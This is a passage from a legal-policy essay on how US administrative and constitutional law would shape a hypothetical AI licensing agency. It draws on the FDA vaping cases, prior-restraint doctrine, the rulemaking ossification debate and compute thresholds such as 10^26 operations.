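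Alito acknowledged that the agency had been unclear, describing it as "feeling its way toward a final stance". Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to disagree with that description, because she thought the FDA had sensibly left applicants some flexibility. The disagreement did not affect the outcome, since the Court also said that the FDA was not required to issue any guidance.

Hickman and colleagues point out that the Court had never before framed this doctrine as a two-step test. The two steps matter because an agency has to explain a change only if a judge first finds that there was one, and judges will rarely find one in guidance full of words like "may" and "generally". The justices assumed, without deciding, that the test applies to non-binding guidance.

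### The marketing plans nobody read

The FDA did not dispute that it had changed its position on marketing plans, but it argued that the mistake was harmless because it had since refused other companies after reading very similar plans.

That argument exposed a conflict in the Court's cases. Judges may uphold a decision only for the reasons the agency gave, so they normally send a flawed decision back to the agency, but the APA also requires them to allow for harmless errors. The Court had stressed sending decisions back in *Calcutt v. FDIC*, a 2023 banking case, and had applied the ordinary harmless-error rule of civil trials in *Shinseki v. Sanders*, a 2009 veterans' benefits case. Neither opinion mentioned the principle behind the other. A post on Notice & Comment credits the Court with finally recognizing the conflict.

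The Court did not resolve the harmless-error question. It found that the Fifth Circuit had gone too far in holding that an error is harmless only if the law compelled the agency to reach the same result, because judges can also overlook an error that clearly "had no bearing" on the procedure or the outcome. But the FDA had perhaps gone too far as well, since it could cite no earlier case that excused a legal mistake because a later decision showed what the agency would have done. The justices returned the question to the Fifth Circuit with little additional guidance, according to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025). Later that month they sent back a second case, brought by five other manufacturers, for reconsideration in light of the first ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Send Vaping Case Back to Fifth Circuit After FDA Win*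 (2025).

Other appeals courts have mostly sided with the FDA on this point. In the Ninth Circuit's *Drip More LLC v. FDA* (2026), the maker of Candy King liquids complained that the agency had ignored its plan. The judges found any error harmless because the company could not say how its plan differed from measures the FDA had already found ineffective. Five other circuits had reasoned similarly. In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit instead ruled for a company whose plan included technology to trace its products and prevent counterfeits.

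If the agency refuses to read the Model M developer's plan for blocking dangerous biology requests, the developer should expect the same question. It would need to identify something in the plan that the agency had not seen fail before. That should be easier for AI than for e-cigarettes, at least in the early years, because the agency will have seen few safeguards fail.

### Case by case, or by rule

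After the Supreme Court's decision, manufacturers concentrated on an argument the Court had expressly left open. They said that the FDA could not impose its standard through individual refusals and should have issued a regulation after publishing a draft and letting the industry comment.

The Supreme Court held in its second *Chenery* decision, in 1947, that an agency may usually develop its standards either by regulation or by deciding cases, unless Congress has said otherwise. On 24 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected one version of the manufacturers' argument in *VDX Distro v. FDA*. The tobacco statute has a special procedure for product standards, such as a ban on an ingredient, but the court thought the comparison test was "a balancing test, not a ban", as quoted by FDA Law Blog.

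Eight weeks later, on 19 August, another panel of the same court accepted a different version. In the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), Judge Jerry Smith held that the standard was a rule under the APA itself, whatever the FDA called it. It bound the agency's reviewers and applied to an unlimited number of future applicants. The court cancelled the refusals and told the FDA to rethink the standard, adopt it properly or find another lawful course. The products remain illegal to sell in the meantime. (The court also let manufacturers from outside its region sue there alongside local shops, which it had allowed in earlier cases under a similar statute.)

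The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result nine days earlier. In *Drip More* it asked only whether Congress had required a regulation, and found that it had not. The company also argued that the general worry about flavours did not apply to its products, because its records of about 650 online sales listed no under-age buyers and no child in a national survey had named its brand. The judges were not persuaded. They reasoned that shops do not knowingly record illegal sales, that children often get e-cigarettes from friends, and that the company never explained why a flavour called Berry Dweebz would appeal to adults but not to children.

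Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) expected the FDA to appeal against *NicQuid*. The ruling's argument from numbers is weak. Judge Smith thought it implausible that more than a million refusals could rest on indistinguishable facts, but the 1.2 million products refused in the FDA's first wave came from 320 applicants, an average of 3,750 each, and Triton and Vapetasia had pooled money with similar firms to pay for shared evidence. If many companies submit the same literature review, an honest reviewer will reject it many times. The internal memoranda are better evidence that reviewers had no choice.

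Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026), written by the manufacturers' lawyers, lists three situations in which an agency may properly make policy case by case: it faces an issue that nobody foresaw, it has little experience of the field, or the facts vary too much for a general rule. An agency that had just begun to license frontier models could claim to be in all three. That claim would weaken with each refusal, and it would look weak if staff had instructed reviewers in a memorandum to reject every application that lacked a particular trial.

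An AI agency can therefore develop a criterion from the applications it decides if its statute already points towards that criterion, it has promised nothing different, and its staff can accept other evidence in practice. It must warn applicants first if Congress requires a regulation or if it wants to depart from something it told them. In the Fifth Circuit, at least while *NicQuid* stands, it must also publish a draft and take comments before it applies any test that leaves its staff no discretion.

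### Tests with a short life

AI tests quickly stop being useful because models reach the maximum score, questions leak into training data, or a new model learns to recognise the test. Suppose the agency told developers in January how to measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biology, then decided in May that 60 volunteers were too few and asked for 240. Whether it had legally changed its position would depend on the wording it used in January.

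| What the agency said in January | Did it change its position in May? | What it owes the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | A reasoned decision on the application |
| "Trials of various sizes may be informative" | No | The same |
| "A trial with 60 volunteers will be sufficient" | Yes | An acknowledgement, good reasons and attention to reliance |
| "We will consider your safeguards", but it did not | Yes | Probably a new decision, unless the mistake was clearly harmless |

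The agency could easily give good reasons, because it could show how wide the uncertainty from 60 volunteers was. The developer would have more trouble proving reliance. It may have spent months and a lot of money on the smaller trial, but the Supreme Court contrasted the e-cigarette companies with an industry that had relied on a policy for decades, and no AI developer could claim similar reliance under a new statute.

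These rules give an agency a reason to say as little as possible, because a court is less likely to find that it has changed its position if its guidance was vague. Developers would prefer a precise protocol, and so would anyone who wants to compare results across laboratories. But an agency that publishes one takes on a legal duty to explain every departure from it.

Regulations would give developers more warning but take longer to issue. The FDA took about two years to turn its 2019 proposal into a final regulation. An AI agency that replaced its test every four months would have replaced it six times in that period. The agency might do better to put only the stable matters into a regulation, such as what the test must measure, how much notice developers get of a new version, and which version applies to an application already under review. It could keep the protocol itself in a technical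 document. In the Fifth Circuit, that document might still count as a rule if staff had to follow it rigidly, so the agency would have to consider other evidence and be able to show that it sometimes accepted such evidence. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting protocol updates from the comment procedure.

Guaranteeing that the agency will apply the version of the criteria in force on the filing date would be fair to developers, but the agency might then have to judge a model by a test it knows the model can recognise. A regulation could let it use the newer test anyway if the agency explains the urgency and gives the developer time to respond.

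### Fair notice and vagueness

The Constitution's guarantee of due process provides a separate protection. A law is void for vagueness if it does not give people fair notice of what it forbids or requires, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. The Supreme Court declined to apply the due process guarantee in the e-cigarette case because the companies had barely argued it.

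A dispute over swearing on television shows how fair notice differs from the change-in-position test. For years the Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated expletives in live broadcasts. In 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent, and it applied this policy to programmes that had already aired. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the Commission had given adequate reasons for the change. In 2012, in the same litigation, the Court unanimously set aside the Commission's orders against Fox and ABC because the broadcasters had no notice of the policy when they aired the programmes. An agency can therefore be entitled to adopt a new standard but not to apply it to earlier conduct.

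Courts apply fair notice most readily when an agency punishes someone, but the D.C. Circuit has extended the principle to applicants, who have done nothing wrong and can usually try again after a refusal. In *Satellite Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1987), the FCC had dismissed a company's licence applications because the company had filed them at the wrong office, under rules that did not clearly identify the right one. The court held that the agency could not penalise the company for reasonably interpreting unclear rules.

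The developer of Model M could use that case if it had missed an obscure formal requirement. It would have more difficulty attacking the 25-point limit, because that challenge would be about how the agency weighed the evidence, and applicants know the agency will weigh it. The developer would have a much stronger case if the agency fined it for releasing a model when nobody could have told that the model needed a licence. Judges would be more demanding still if the penalties were criminal.

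Vagueness challenges to economic regulation seldom succeed. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licence requirement for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, partly because businesses can study the law and ask officials what it means. A frontier developer with a legal department could do the same with "catastrophic risk". The Court added that the standard is stricter where a law threatens free speech, so a developer's challenge could face a more favourable test if releasing a model is speech.

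### Licences to speak

A licensing requirement for speech can be invalid simply because it lacks criteria. In 1963 the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth helped lead a march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city could refuse a permit whenever it thought that "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969) the Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that a law requiring a licence for speech needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

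The challenger does not have to apply first. An Ohio city let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on the pavement, on whatever terms he thought necessary and reasonable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a newspaper that had never asked for a permit won its challenge. The Court explained that without criteria, a publisher may soften its coverage to keep the mayor happy, and a judge cannot tell whether the mayor refused a permit because of what the paper printed.

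An ordinary regulator has no such duty to settle its criteria in advance, as the e-cigarette case shows. But if releasing a model were speech, courts could strike down a statute that let officials refuse any model they considered dangerous, even before officials had refused one. A compulsory version of the present voluntary arrangement, with classified benchmarks and no published pass mark, would be an obvious target for such a challenge. The agency could reduce the risk by keeping the questions secret but publishing the pass mark and the scoring method.

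The criteria need not be precise. Chicago required permits for large events in its parks and could refuse a permit if the event would present "an unreasonable danger to the health or safety" of the public. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court unanimously upheld the scheme, noting that officials had to decide within a fixed time and explain a refusal in writing. An AI law with similar wording might survive, though Chicago's officials could draw on long experience of what makes a crowd dangerous. The Court has also limited the *Lakewood* rule to laws closely connected with expression, so it does not apply to building permits merely because someone might build a theatre.

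Judges are stricter when officials examine the content of speech before allowing it. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and carry the burden of proof there. Later cases have relaxed some of these requirements for business licences. If the full rule applied to Model M, the burden of proof would move from the developer to the agency.

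Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow approval regulation even if they treated AI development or outputs as speech, because a licensing procedure can include enough safeguards for developers. They expect courts to be far stricter with a scheme for classifying AI research, requiring the government to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

### Whether weights, code and outputs are speech

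In the best-known case on software, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he wrote in the 1990s. He planned to publish it both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that this requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place. The panel reasoned that cryptographers used source code to exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants too few procedural protections.

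That ruling would help a developer facing another order like the one of June 2026, since Congress's exemption of export controls from APA review does not block constitutional claims. But it is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules before those judges decided. The panel had also limited its ruling to source code.

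Two other appeals courts have since found that source code is speech, while allowing the government to regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed.

Mark and Scher apply this distinction to each part of a frontier model. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. But they compare weights to object code, which gives instructions to a computer, because nobody communicates by reading trillions of parameters. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, which makes it hard to separate what the software does from what it expresses.

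The analogy with object code is also weaker for published weights. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine a model, reproduce results and build on them, much as Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle. A university laboratory would have a better argument than a company that sells access and keeps its weights secret.

Model outputs are the hardest part. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights of its own, but they think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce, even when the model does not do exactly what the person intended. Listeners also have a right to receive speech, regardless of who or what produces it. Courts have begun to consider the question but have not settled it. In October 2024, a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive election content, in a case brought by the maker of an AI-assisted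 parody video. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

Mark and Scher think the agency's constitutional position and its safety argument would both be strongest when it refused to let a developer publish weights. Blocking a service that people use to write and ask questions would raise a more serious speech claim.

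### How much deference would survive

Even if a court treated a model's release as speech, the government would not automatically lose. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed a law that would bar the video app from the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law had to satisfy the First Amendment, and applied intermediate scrutiny. That test requires a restriction to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to burden no more speech than necessary by any substantial margin.

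The justices upheld the law without dissent, on the ground that China could use the app to collect data on its 170 million American users. The government had not shown that China had already done so, but the Court gave substantial weight to the government's forecast because officials often have to act on incomplete information about national security. An agency could argue that the trial of Model M likewise supports a reasonable forecast of a danger that has not yet occurred.

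The comparison has limits. Congress itself singled out TikTok after years of official investigation, whereas an AI agency would be acting on a single trial. The justices also stressed that they were ruling on one app with an unusual combination of scale and foreign control. They found that the law's main justification was unrelated to what people said on TikTok, but the agency would be refusing Model M because of what it tells people about biology. A court might well consider this a restriction on content.

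Judges normally uphold a content restriction only if it is the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest, but they have still shown the government some deference on the facts. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), campaigners wanted to teach peaceful ways of pursuing their aims to groups that the United States had listed as terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such training by six votes to three. It accepted the government's judgement that even peaceful help could free resources for violence, but said that national security did not excuse judges from applying the First Amendment themselves.

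For Model M, a judge might therefore still defer somewhat to the agency on what the trial shows, but very little on how to respond. Under ordinary review, the agency only has to consider milder measures and explain why it rejected them. If the refusal restricted speech because of its content, the judge would decide whether those measures were enough. The judge could accept that the model might help untrained people do dangerous biology and still strike down the refusal, reasoning that the developer could block questions on that subject and let everyone else use the model.

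## Whether fear of litigation pushes regulators toward rigid proxies

An agency's lawyers could conclude from the cases so far that officials who use their judgement have to explain it, and that every sentence of the explanation gives a challenger something to attack. In the better of the two letters refusing Model M, the agency had to defend a 25-point limit, the advice of outside biologists and the decision to wait for a larger trial. If the agency instead refused every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, staff would apply the same limit to everyone, and a developer above it would have little to argue about.

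An agency that based approvals on computing power would be using a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the risk that matters. One worry about judicial review is that it drives agencies to such proxies. A number is easier to defend in court than an open-ended judgement, so a cautious agency picks the number, even if it tracks the danger badly. After winning a lawsuit over the number, the agency leaves it alone, because changing it would mean compiling a new record and probably facing another lawsuit.

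The rulings on safety standards weaken part of this argument, because they show that a numerical standard protects an agency in court only if the agency can show where the number came from. Judges rejected OSHA's benzene limit, the vehicle regulator's skid number and CPSC's cancer estimate, but upheld EPA's judgement about lead in petrol, which the agency admitted was uncertain.

### OSHA's one in a thousand

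The best evidence that fear of litigation pushes regulators toward rigid proxies comes from OSHA. After losing the benzene case in 1980, the agency turned Justice Stevens's example of a significant risk, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, into a benchmark. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), it has generally treated one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant, although the ruling does not require that figure. A cautious lawyer would recommend this number because a lower court is unlikely to call a risk insignificant when it matches the Supreme Court's own example.

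The one-in-a-thousand benchmark is a level of risk at which OSHA feels safe in court, not a minimum, since the agency once suggested that a risk of about six in a million from formaldehyde could also be significant. The benchmark also determines only whether OSHA may act, while the limit itself depends largely on what industry can feasibly achieve. OSHA (2006) estimated that its new limit for hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, would still leave 10 to 45 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, at least ten times the benchmark.

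OSHA has had far more trouble with the calculations that show whether a chemical exceeds the benchmark. In 1989 it tried a shortcut, a single rule that tightened the limits for 212 chemicals and added limits for 164 more without calculating the risk for most of them. Instead, it looked for studies showing harm at concentrations the old limits allowed, and often set the new limit by applying a safety factor, which is a margin below the lowest dose that had caused harm or below a dose that had caused none. It expected the rule to prevent 683 deaths a year.

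Industry groups and unions challenged only 23 of OSHA's chemical exposure limits, the unions partly because they thought several were too weak. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit cancelled all the limits, including the unchallenged ones. It held that OSHA had not quantified the risk from individual chemicals or explained how it chose its safety factors, even though those factors were the kind of simple rule of thumb that courts are supposed to favor.

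OSHA responded by analysing fewer chemicals more thoroughly. In the mid-1990s it narrowed a list of 60 priority substances to 20 and then to seven. It studied those for several years but issued no rule, because exposure to some had fallen in the meantime and assessing others would have cost too much. With few exceptions, the limits that OSHA adopted in 1971 still apply, and most of them came from a professional association's 1968 list. This history supports the last step of the argument better than the earlier ones. Fear of the courts did not produce the old limits, but the burden of defending new ones has kept them in force long after the science changed.

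### The science charade

An agency can also make a policy choice and present it as a scientific finding. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, argues that regulators of toxic chemicals did this routinely. She starts from the physicist Alvin Weinberg's idea of "trans-science", meaning questions that people can ask in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. Researchers can count the tumours that high doses of formaldehyde cause in mice, but estimating what low doses do to people requires choosing a model, and no experiment shows which model is right. For the solvent perchloroethylene, experts tried two plausible values for each of three such choices, and the highest resulting estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

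Wagner thinks judges reward agencies for hiding these choices. Judges demand a detailed technical justification but barely examine it once the agency says the matter lies at the frontiers of science. OSHA lost the benzene case after being unusually candid about its uncertainty. It then had to produce precise-looking estimates, knowing that a different model could change them a millionfold.

A regulator that uses a rigid proxy, such as a compute threshold, admits that it is not measuring danger, but a regulator engaged in the charade claims a measurement it does not have. With Model M, the agency might announce that its trial had "found a 17-point increase in dangerous capability" without giving the margin of error or mentioning the doubt about whether the harmless stand-in resembles the real task.

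Wagner relies on court rulings and examples and does not count how often agencies behave this way. She concedes that the effect of judicial review on agencies is "still an open question", though she finds general agreement that it delays standards for toxic substances. She also describes motives unrelated to judges. Voters want both lighter regulation and almost complete safety, so a politician gains by presenting a compromise between lives and jobs as a technical result. Technical language also keeps ordinary people from commenting.

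The Supreme Court has since been more tolerant of agencies that admit uncertainty than Wagner feared, notably in *Prometheus*, where the Federal Communications Commission won despite its thin data. Even in the benzene case, OSHA lost because it had not found a significant risk, not because it admitted doubt.

Wagner's history includes a true proxy, the technology-based standard, and difficulty of measurement seems to explain its use better than fear of judges does. In the 1970s Congress told agencies to limit toxic pollution to levels that protect health. By her count, they had issued fewer than 15% of the necessary standards by 1987. Congress switched in several major statutes to requiring whatever the best available technology could achieve, which regulators can observe without knowing how many people a pollutant harms. Technology-based laws produced, on average, three times as many final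 standards in the same time. In 1972, two members of the House had already blamed the failure of water pollution control on its "staggering complexity", because officials had to work backwards from the condition of a river to a limit for each pipe.

The faster approach could leave pollution at dangerous levels where the best equipment was not good enough, so Congress added health-based limits as a backstop. Wagner found these limits difficult, if not impossible, to enforce.

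### From vehicle standards to recalls

Much of the debate about fear of courts goes back to the vehicle regulator, NHTSA. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst blamed the legal environment for NHTSA's retreat from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars. In their 2017 update, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, they explain that Congress had expected NHTSA to write rules that forced carmakers to develop new safety technology, and had added the recall power almost as an afterthought.

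NHTSA lost six of the ten lawsuits over its rules between 1968 and 1978, including the crash-dummy and truck-brake cases. Over roughly the same period it won a series of recall cases. Judges accepted that a car model had a dangerous defect when more than a trivial number of its safety-related parts had failed, even if the cause was unknown and nobody had crashed. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80, and by the mid-1980s NHTSA had almost stopped writing major rules.

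The case shows that defeats in court can change what an agency does, but the change was the opposite of the one predicted. NHTSA gave up numerical standards, which judges had faulted, and turned to individual cases about an open-ended word, "defect". If anything, the new approach was the one that relied on a proxy, because it used a count of broken parts to measure danger on the road. A 2008 survey attributed only 2.4% of accidents to vehicle failure, although one econometric study estimated that recalling a model cuts its accidents by about a tenth.

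The courts were not the only cause of the slowdown in NHTSA's rulemaking. In the early 1970s, the agency's rules led carmakers to install a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. Motorists hated it, and in 1974 Congress passed a law that banned it and strengthened the agency's recall power. Later, the White House delayed rules by demanding cost-benefit analysis. Mashaw and Harfst themselves call the lull in rulemaking from the late 1980s to 2002 "massively over-determined". The law professor Cary Coglianese went further, disputing in 2013 Senate testimony that the data showed a slowdown in rules or a surge in recalls.

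When NHTSA returned to rulemaking, it mostly required carmakers to do what they were already doing. In 2005, 5% of cars could be bought with a rear-view camera, but 85% of models offered one by the time the agency required them in 2014. NHTSA once proposed a safety standard for power windows and estimated its costs and benefits at zero because the industry already complied. Challengers sued over the agency's rules 17 times in its first 20 years and seven times in the next 30. Mashaw and Harfst reject the idea that so few lawsuits prove the courts had little influence, since companies rarely sue over rules that require nothing new of them.

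An AI agency could likewise turn developers' existing safety tests into binding requirements. Developers would have little reason to sue, and the requirements would make little difference except to a company that had planned to drop its tests.

### The ossification debate

Scholars have tried to measure how legal risk affects rulemaking in general. The usual term for this effect is "ossification", which Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of EPA, coined at a conference in 1990. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that courts, the White House and Congress had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies regulated too little and too slowly, abandoned proposals, or resorted to improper methods. Richard Pierce, another law professor, put most of the blame on judges. He reasoned that an agency will write few rules if it expects each one to take five to ten years and then have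 only an even chance in court.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against rulemaking at the Interior Department, whose work ranges from endangered species to mining and national parks. They traced 2,792 proposals between 1950 and 1990 and compared the years before 1976 with the years after, when courts were reviewing rules more strictly. They chose Interior partly because its main rule-writing bureaus existed throughout the period, whereas EPA and OSHA dated only from 1970.

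| Measure | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed and completed each year | Baseline (from 1955) | More than 50% higher |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Completed rules finished within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Completed rules finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |

The department wrote more rules without abandoning more of them, but it took longer to finish them. The growth in rules is weak evidence that legal risk did no harm, because Congress was also giving the department more to do. After the Endangered Species Act of 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service's output rose by more than 170%. Yackee and Yackee also admit that they could not count rules the department never proposed, and that they measured only the time after a proposal appeared. An agency worried about a lawsuit would do much of its extra work, and drop its riskiest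 ideas, before that point.

Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies could still issue many rules fairly quickly, and that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, at least until a proposal had been pending for some time. But the data begin after ossification had supposedly set in, so they offer no earlier period for comparison.

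Losing in court may also matter less than agencies fear. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, William Jordan examined 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back and concluded that review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals". That fits the rule that an agency may reach the same result again for better reasons. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) adds that individual case studies cannot separate the effect of oversight from the effects of policy uncertainty or disputes inside an agency, which can also delay a rule.

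Those who believe rulemaking has ossified were not persuaded. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* argues that the delays are serious by any plausible standard, and cites many experts on particular agencies who agree. Part of the disagreement is about which rules matter. Yackee and Yackee mostly describe the average rule, and they accept that a few contested rules may take far longer. A decision about a frontier model would be contested, as was the recent revision of the national limit on fine particles in the air. According to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, EPA took three years to change that one limit, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

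These studies count rules and days, so they do not test whether legal risk makes agencies prefer proxies. A proper test would compare how often agencies use simple numerical cutoffs under close judicial review and under almost none.

### Other ways to avoid a lawsuit

An agency that fears litigation can regulate less instead of setting a numerical threshold. After the Fifth Circuit threw out CPSC's ban on foam insulation in 1983, the agency did not try to regulate another toxic product for at least eight years, according to McGarity. This is a single case, and politics or money might explain it equally well. Under a licensing law, an official who wanted to avoid lawsuits would approve more models, since developers can usually sue and worried members of the public usually cannot.

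Deciding case by case lets an agency avoid committing to a general standard that litigants could challenge. NHTSA did this with recalls and the FDA with e-cigarettes. After the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid* ruling, though, an unpublished proxy may be harder to defend in that court than a flexible judgement or a published rule.

Judges have even less to review when regulators use informal pressure. NHTSA now relies heavily on voluntary agreements with carmakers, non-binding guidance and five-star crash-test ratings for car buyers. The voluntary arrangement for frontier models is similar.

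Settling a lawsuit can also lead an agency to adopt a proxy. In the 1970s EPA settled a suit over toxic water pollutants by agreeing to base its limits on available technology instead of health effects, and Congress later wrote that approach into the Clean Water Act with a list of 126 substances. The plaintiffs were environmental groups who wanted EPA to move faster, not companies resisting regulation. Agencies can also bargain before they write a rule. NHTSA's chief counsel said in 2026 that the agency was considering a return to negotiated rulemaking, in which it works out a rule with a small group of companies and other interested parties, according to Mobility Engineering's *WCX* (2026). Only a few companies build frontier models, so an AI agency could easily negotiate its tests with them. Safety groups left out of the negotiations might then lack standing to challenge the result.

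### Compute thresholds

The most prominent proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. State laws use the same figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though the developer may argue otherwise.

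Fear of litigation is a poor explanation for these computing-power thresholds, because the officials who set them had little to fear from arbitrary-and-capricious review. Legislatures wrote some of them into statutes, which nobody can challenge on that ground. The Biden administration's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations came from a presidential order, and the APA does not apply to presidents. Commerce controls exports of advanced chips partly by their computing performance, and Congress has exempted export controls from ordinary APA review.

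Ease of measurement explains the choice better. A developer can work out a model's compute before training it, by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the training time. Suppose a company plans to use 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so the company would cross the line after

10^26 / (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds

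or about 145 days. It would know in advance whether the law applied. The trial of Model M, by contrast, could start only when the model existed, and left a margin of error of 23 points either way.

The FRONTIER Act also uses a compute threshold for a limited purpose, to decide which developers must publish reports on their models. Revenue and spending on AI determine whether a developer must also undergo an annual audit or hire an independent verifier. Suspending a model requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the verifiers must judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. So the bill relies on numbers for coverage, where a mistake means some extra paperwork for a company, and on judgement for suspension, where a lawsuit is most likely. An agency or legislature that feared courts above all would use judgement for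 coverage and numbers for suspension.

Legal risk may still play a small part in the choice. A numerical line gives developers fair notice that they need to comply, which largely prevents complaints that a law is too vague. But the number is less definite than it appears, because someone must decide which later changes count as a "substantial modification". The bill gives a Commerce Department official 180 days to write the criteria.

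Training compute is a reasonable guide to capability among models of the same generation, because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable general-purpose models. It is a worse guide across time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. They can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model's operation count may then leave out most of the computing behind its abilities. Letting a finished model work longer on each problem can also improve its answers without adding training compute.

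Suppose, for illustration, that Model M needed 2 × 10^26 operations and that better methods cut the compute needed for the same abilities by two-thirds each year.

| Years after Model M | Compute for the same abilities | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

Within a year, another company could release an equally dangerous model without crossing the American threshold of 10^26 operations. As chips became cheaper, more companies would also cross the threshold with models that by then were unremarkable.

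The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these errors. It lets the Commerce official raise the compute threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. European officials can adjust their threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted, favours compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. That is also a reason to expect less of any compute threshold.

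### When the line no longer fits

Whether a court would uphold an outdated threshold depends on who set it and what it decides.

| Where the threshold appears | A challenger's main argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, to decide who is covered | The law is irrational or restricts speech | Upheld, unless a court applies strict speech rules |
| Regulation, to decide who is covered | The agency refused to update it without a good reason | Usually upheld |
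| Regulation, to decide which models to refuse | The agency ignored better evidence about the model | Vulnerable |
| Internal instruction to staff | The agency ignored evidence and never published the rule | Most vulnerable, especially in the Fifth Circuit |

A developer that thinks an agency's regulation is out of date can ask the agency to change it and sue if the agency refuses. Judges are very reluctant to order new rulemaking, but they expect the agency to explain a refusal when the facts behind the old rule have changed. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected the Agriculture Department's curt refusal to revise its rules on devices that injure show horses, after research the department had commissioned cast doubt on those rules. A one-paragraph refusal to reconsider an AI threshold would probably fail too if the agency's own data showed that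 models below the threshold were as dangerous as those above it.

An agency would find a compute threshold much harder to defend in court if it used the threshold to refuse licences. Suppose the statute lets it refuse a model that "presents a catastrophic risk", and it adopts a regulation refusing every model above 10^27 operations. A developer above that line submits a trial with 240 volunteers in which the model gave no measurable help. If the agency refused to consider the trial, it would be ignoring an important aspect of the problem, as NHTSA did when it failed to consider requiring airbags. The agency would be on safer legal ground if it presumed that such a model is dangerous and let the developer prove otherwise.

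The agency's best defence of a compute threshold would be that nobody has a better test. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in 1989, when EPA based treatment standards for hazardous waste on the best available technology, although the statute referred to minimising threats to health. The court said that the uncertainty of health-based limits supported EPA's choice. This defence gets weaker as testing improves, and an agency that adopted a compute threshold because it lacked validated test criteria would need a new reason to keep it once it had them.

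### The effect of Loper Bright

*Loper Bright* makes it harder for agencies to invent proxies when Congress has named the risk itself. In the 1989 ruling, the court upheld EPA's reading of the waste statute as reasonable, though Wagner called that reading "admittedly creative". Today the agency would have to persuade judges that the best reading of a law about health lets it base its rules on technology. An AI agency that wanted to use compute as a proxy for "catastrophic risk" would face the same difficulty.

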